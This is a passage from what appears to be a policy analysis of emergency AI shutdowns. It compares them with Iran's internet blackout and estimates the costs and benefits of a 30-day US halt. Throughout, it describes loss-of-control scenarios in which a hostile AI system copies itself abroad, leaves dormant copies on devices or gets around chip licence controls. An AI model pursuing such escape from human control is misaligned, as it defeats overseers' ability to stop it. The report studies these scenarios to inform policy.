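*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes a shutdown as technically relatively straightforward if the AI system is confined to data centres. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a simple off switch requires people to recognise the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that emergency shutdown systems are standard in refineries and chemical plants. But a refinery stays in one place, while an AI system that has copied itself abroad would survive the closure of every data centre in the country where it started.

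### Where AI computing is located

The governments that most readily disconnect their citizens host little of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined, including India, Russia, Iran and Myanmar. In a separate estimate based on ownership, Epoch AI found that Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025.

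Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Many of these do little or no AI work, so Epoch AI's estimates are a better guide. Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

If Iran's Security Council closed every data centre in Iran, almost all of the world's AI would keep running. The most important decision would fall to the US government, which has never shut down its own country's internet, so evidence from Iran or Myanmar is weak evidence of what it would do.

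China is a partial exception, since it kept Xinjiang offline for ten months and has the second-largest share of AI computing. Governments with few data centres could also try to stop those in other countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state which loses control of its AI endangers all the others, and that rivals may respond with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. A government that did this would push most of the economic loss onto another country, but it would also risk retaliation or war, which could harm its own leaders far more than a blackout would.

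Competition with other states gives governments another reason not to halt AI. The Internet Governance Project argues that an effective moratorium would need every government and computer company to comply, but each would have a strong incentive to cheat. This is a serious objection to a long worldwide pause, but it applies less to an emergency halt of a few weeks in one country, which needs no treaty. Officials would still worry about falling behind, and some campaigners against AI risk share that worry. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, ControlAI warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, but opposes a US ban on new data centres, partly because acting alone would weaken the country.

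### Who would bear the cost

A typical internet shutdown takes a tool away from a ruler's opponents while the ruler's own offices stay connected, but a halt to AI would deprive the state as well. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), when a country loses access to advanced models, its companies become less able to defend themselves against cyberattacks and less productive than their foreign competitors.

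Officials could exempt themselves from an AI shutdown, as Iranian officials did from internet shutdowns with privileged SIM cards. A US president could stop commercial models and leave military ones running, or stop one company's model and use a competitor's. A partial shutdown makes sense if the danger comes from one known model, but if officials don't know which systems are affected, every exemption is a risk. Leaving on a system with access to weapons or government networks would be especially dangerous.

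The companies that would lose from a halt are also powerful. The heads of five large technology companies could quickly reach the White House by phone, a level of access that few of the small traders who lost their income in Iran's blackout had to even a minister. In Russia, pressure from large businesses helped bring exemptions.

On the other hand, a president might gain votes by confronting these companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites a June poll in which only 27% of US voters said they would support an AI data centre in their community, the lowest figure for any project tested. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which half of US adults said that AI development should be paused, although people can say this in a poll without losing anything.

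A long halt to AI could hurt tens of millions of voters as well as a few companies. Ramzanali (2026) explains in *After the AI Crash* that much of the private lending behind data centres comes from retirement accounts, life insurers and pension funds. Seven technology companies that depend on the AI boom make up 35% of the US stock market. A fall as severe as the dot-com crash of 2000–2002 could wipe more than $20 trillion off American household wealth.

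Internet shutdowns are easy to reverse. When protests end, engineers can reconnect a country within hours. A halt to AI has no such natural end, because turning the computers back on could bring back the danger. Gruetzemacher argues that officials must eliminate the threat before they relax their measures, and warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on other devices. Officials might hesitate to order a halt if they foresaw how hard it would be to end.

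But switching off a model doesn't destroy it, and Anthropic quickly restored Fable 5 once the US government lifted its order. Governments have also ordered internet shutdowns without knowing when they would end. Officials could also order a short AI halt, then find it too risky to lift and end up with a long one.

### The decision rule applied to Iran in 2026

Under the rule set out earlier, a shutdown is worthwhile to the people deciding on it if the reduction in their chance of losing power, multiplied by the value they place on power, exceeds their own share of the cost. For Iran's 86-day blackout, we assume the country lost $6 billion, the lower estimate that includes indirect costs.

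The value of power is much harder to estimate. Reuters calculated in 2013 that Setad, a business organisation controlled by Iran's supreme leader, held about $95 billion in assets. If the ruling group fell, its members would not lose all the assets they control, but they could also lose their freedom or their lives. The table shows how much the blackout would have to reduce the group's chance of losing power to be worthwhile, if power is worth $10 billion or $50 billion to the group.

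| Value of power to the ruling group | If it bears 5% of the loss | If it bears 20% | If it bears all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 3 points | 12 points | 60 points |
| $50 billion | 0.6 points | 2.4 points | 12 points |

At the start of the war, the supreme leader was dead and the largest protests in years had ended only weeks earlier. Iran's rulers could easily have believed that a blackout would improve their chances by three percentage points, but hardly by 60.

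Whether the blackout was worthwhile to the rulers therefore depends on the share of the loss they bore. If they bore around 5%, it was worthwhile whichever of the two values they placed on power. If they bore the whole loss, it was worthwhile only if they valued power very highly and were very confident that the blackout would work. Nobody has measured that share, but the exemptions for favoured users and the domestic network that kept banks running suggest it was small.

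### A 30-day halt in the United States

Suppose the US government orders every large AI data centre in the country to stop for 30 days. US GDP was $29.18 trillion in 2024. With growth of about 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, it would be roughly $32 trillion in 2026, or $2.6 trillion every 30 days.

By the writer Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. In a securities filing, Anthropic alone reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter. If US data centres earn $200 billion a year from AI services, a figure chosen to allow for growth and for other companies, they earn $16 billion in 30 days. Ramzanali reports that five large technology companies expected to invest about $700 billion in 2026, or $58 billion in 30 days.

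The wider losses depend on what stops. In the light version below, businesses that use AI lose only as much output as they would have spent on it, and investment resumes later. In the medium version, they lose output worth five times that spending, and companies permanently cancel a month of investment. In the heavy version, officials shut down whole buildings and stop so many unrelated online services that the country also loses a tenth of its output for the month.

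| Loss over 30 days ($ billion) | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI services | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Output of businesses that use AI | 16 | 80 | 80 |
| Cancelled investment | 0 | 58 | 58 |
| Unrelated online services | 0 | 0 | 263 |
| Total | 32 | 154 | 417 |
| Share of annual GDP | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Only the heavy version matches Iran's blackout as a share of GDP. That version could happen because AI data centres do much more than run the best-known models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that leading AI developers use only a minority of the world's AI computing power. The totals could be too high or too low. Much of the investment goes on imported chips, so cancelling it would reduce US output by less than $58 billion, but none of the totals includes falling share prices.

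Officials would have to weigh this loss against the disaster they hoped to prevent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) estimates the economic damage from several loss-of-control scenarios. For one scenario, it averages estimates of the cost of Covid-19, including one of $15 trillion. For another, it scales up hurricane damage to the whole United States, which gives $25.4 trillion in one calculation. These comparisons with other kinds of disaster are rough, but they provide a trial figure for the damage.

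If the disaster would cost the country $25.4 trillion, the light halt is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than 0.13 percentage points. The threshold is 0.6 points for the medium halt and 1.6 for the heavy one. The reduction depends on how likely the disaster is without a halt and how likely the halt is to prevent it.

| Chance of disaster without a halt | Chance that the halt would prevent it | Reduction | Worthwhile versions |
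|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5 points | All three |
| 2% | 50% | 1 point | Light and medium |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5 points | Light only |
| 2% | 5% | 0.1 points | None |

Whether a US halt would be worth its cost depends mainly on how much it would reduce the danger, which is unknown. The heavy halt costs 13 times as much as the light one, but the reductions in the table differ by a factor of 50, and experts disagree about the danger by even more. Knowing whether the system had already copied itself outside the country would help more than better economic estimates, because a US halt would do little if it had. Someone who thought human extinction was at stake would value preventing it far above $25.4 trillion, and would accept a heavy halt for almost any real reduction in the danger.

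This calculation assumes the government cares equally about everyone's losses. Suppose instead that the president's political allies would bear 20% of the cost of the halt but only 5% of the damage from the disaster. Each dollar of halt cost would then count four times as much to them as each dollar of disaster damage, and the medium halt would need a reduction of 2.4 points instead of 0.6. If the two shares were equal, the required reduction would stay at 0.6 points. Iran's rulers moved most of the cost of their blackout onto other people, but if a US president halted AI, an unusually large share of the cost might fall on political donors and investors.

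### Incidents that would make officials likelier to act

Officials would be most likely to order an expensive shutdown if an AI system had already caused visible deaths or damage at home and the attack was still going on. Warnings and smaller incidents have led mostly to proposed laws, such as the AI Kill Switch Act. An attack on government networks or leaders' own communications would probably produce a faster response than one on a private company, because the decision-makers would feel threatened themselves.

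Governments would also find it easier to order a halt if responsibility for the attack were clear. If investigators could trace it to one model on known machines, officials could choose a narrow measure and defend it afterwards. This would be easier still if the model belonged to a foreign company or a small domestic one. If a hostile state might be behind the attack, officials would probably argue for a long time, and perhaps make military preparations, before anyone ordered a halt.

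Leaders' beliefs about how easily they could stop an AI system would also affect when they act. President Trump said in 2026 that people would "always have something to stop them", Axios reported. A president who believes this may see little risk in waiting, but a system that is easy to stop at first may spread to other countries within days.

Preparation could make officials more willing to act by reducing the harm from a shutdown of computers or networks. Gruetzemacher recommends strengthening food and medicine supplies and backup power for this purpose. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should work only with a valid licence, Axios reported. Officials could then in principle stop particular chips without closing the building that houses them, though the technology would have to withstand an AI system trying to get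 around it.

Governments are least likely to halt AI systems if control is lost gradually. Gruetzemacher describes how organisations could come to depend on AI over several years, while their staff lost the skills to work without it and supervision weakened. Ministers would have no single attack to respond to, and the cost of stopping would rise each year as more hospitals, banks and government offices relied on the systems.
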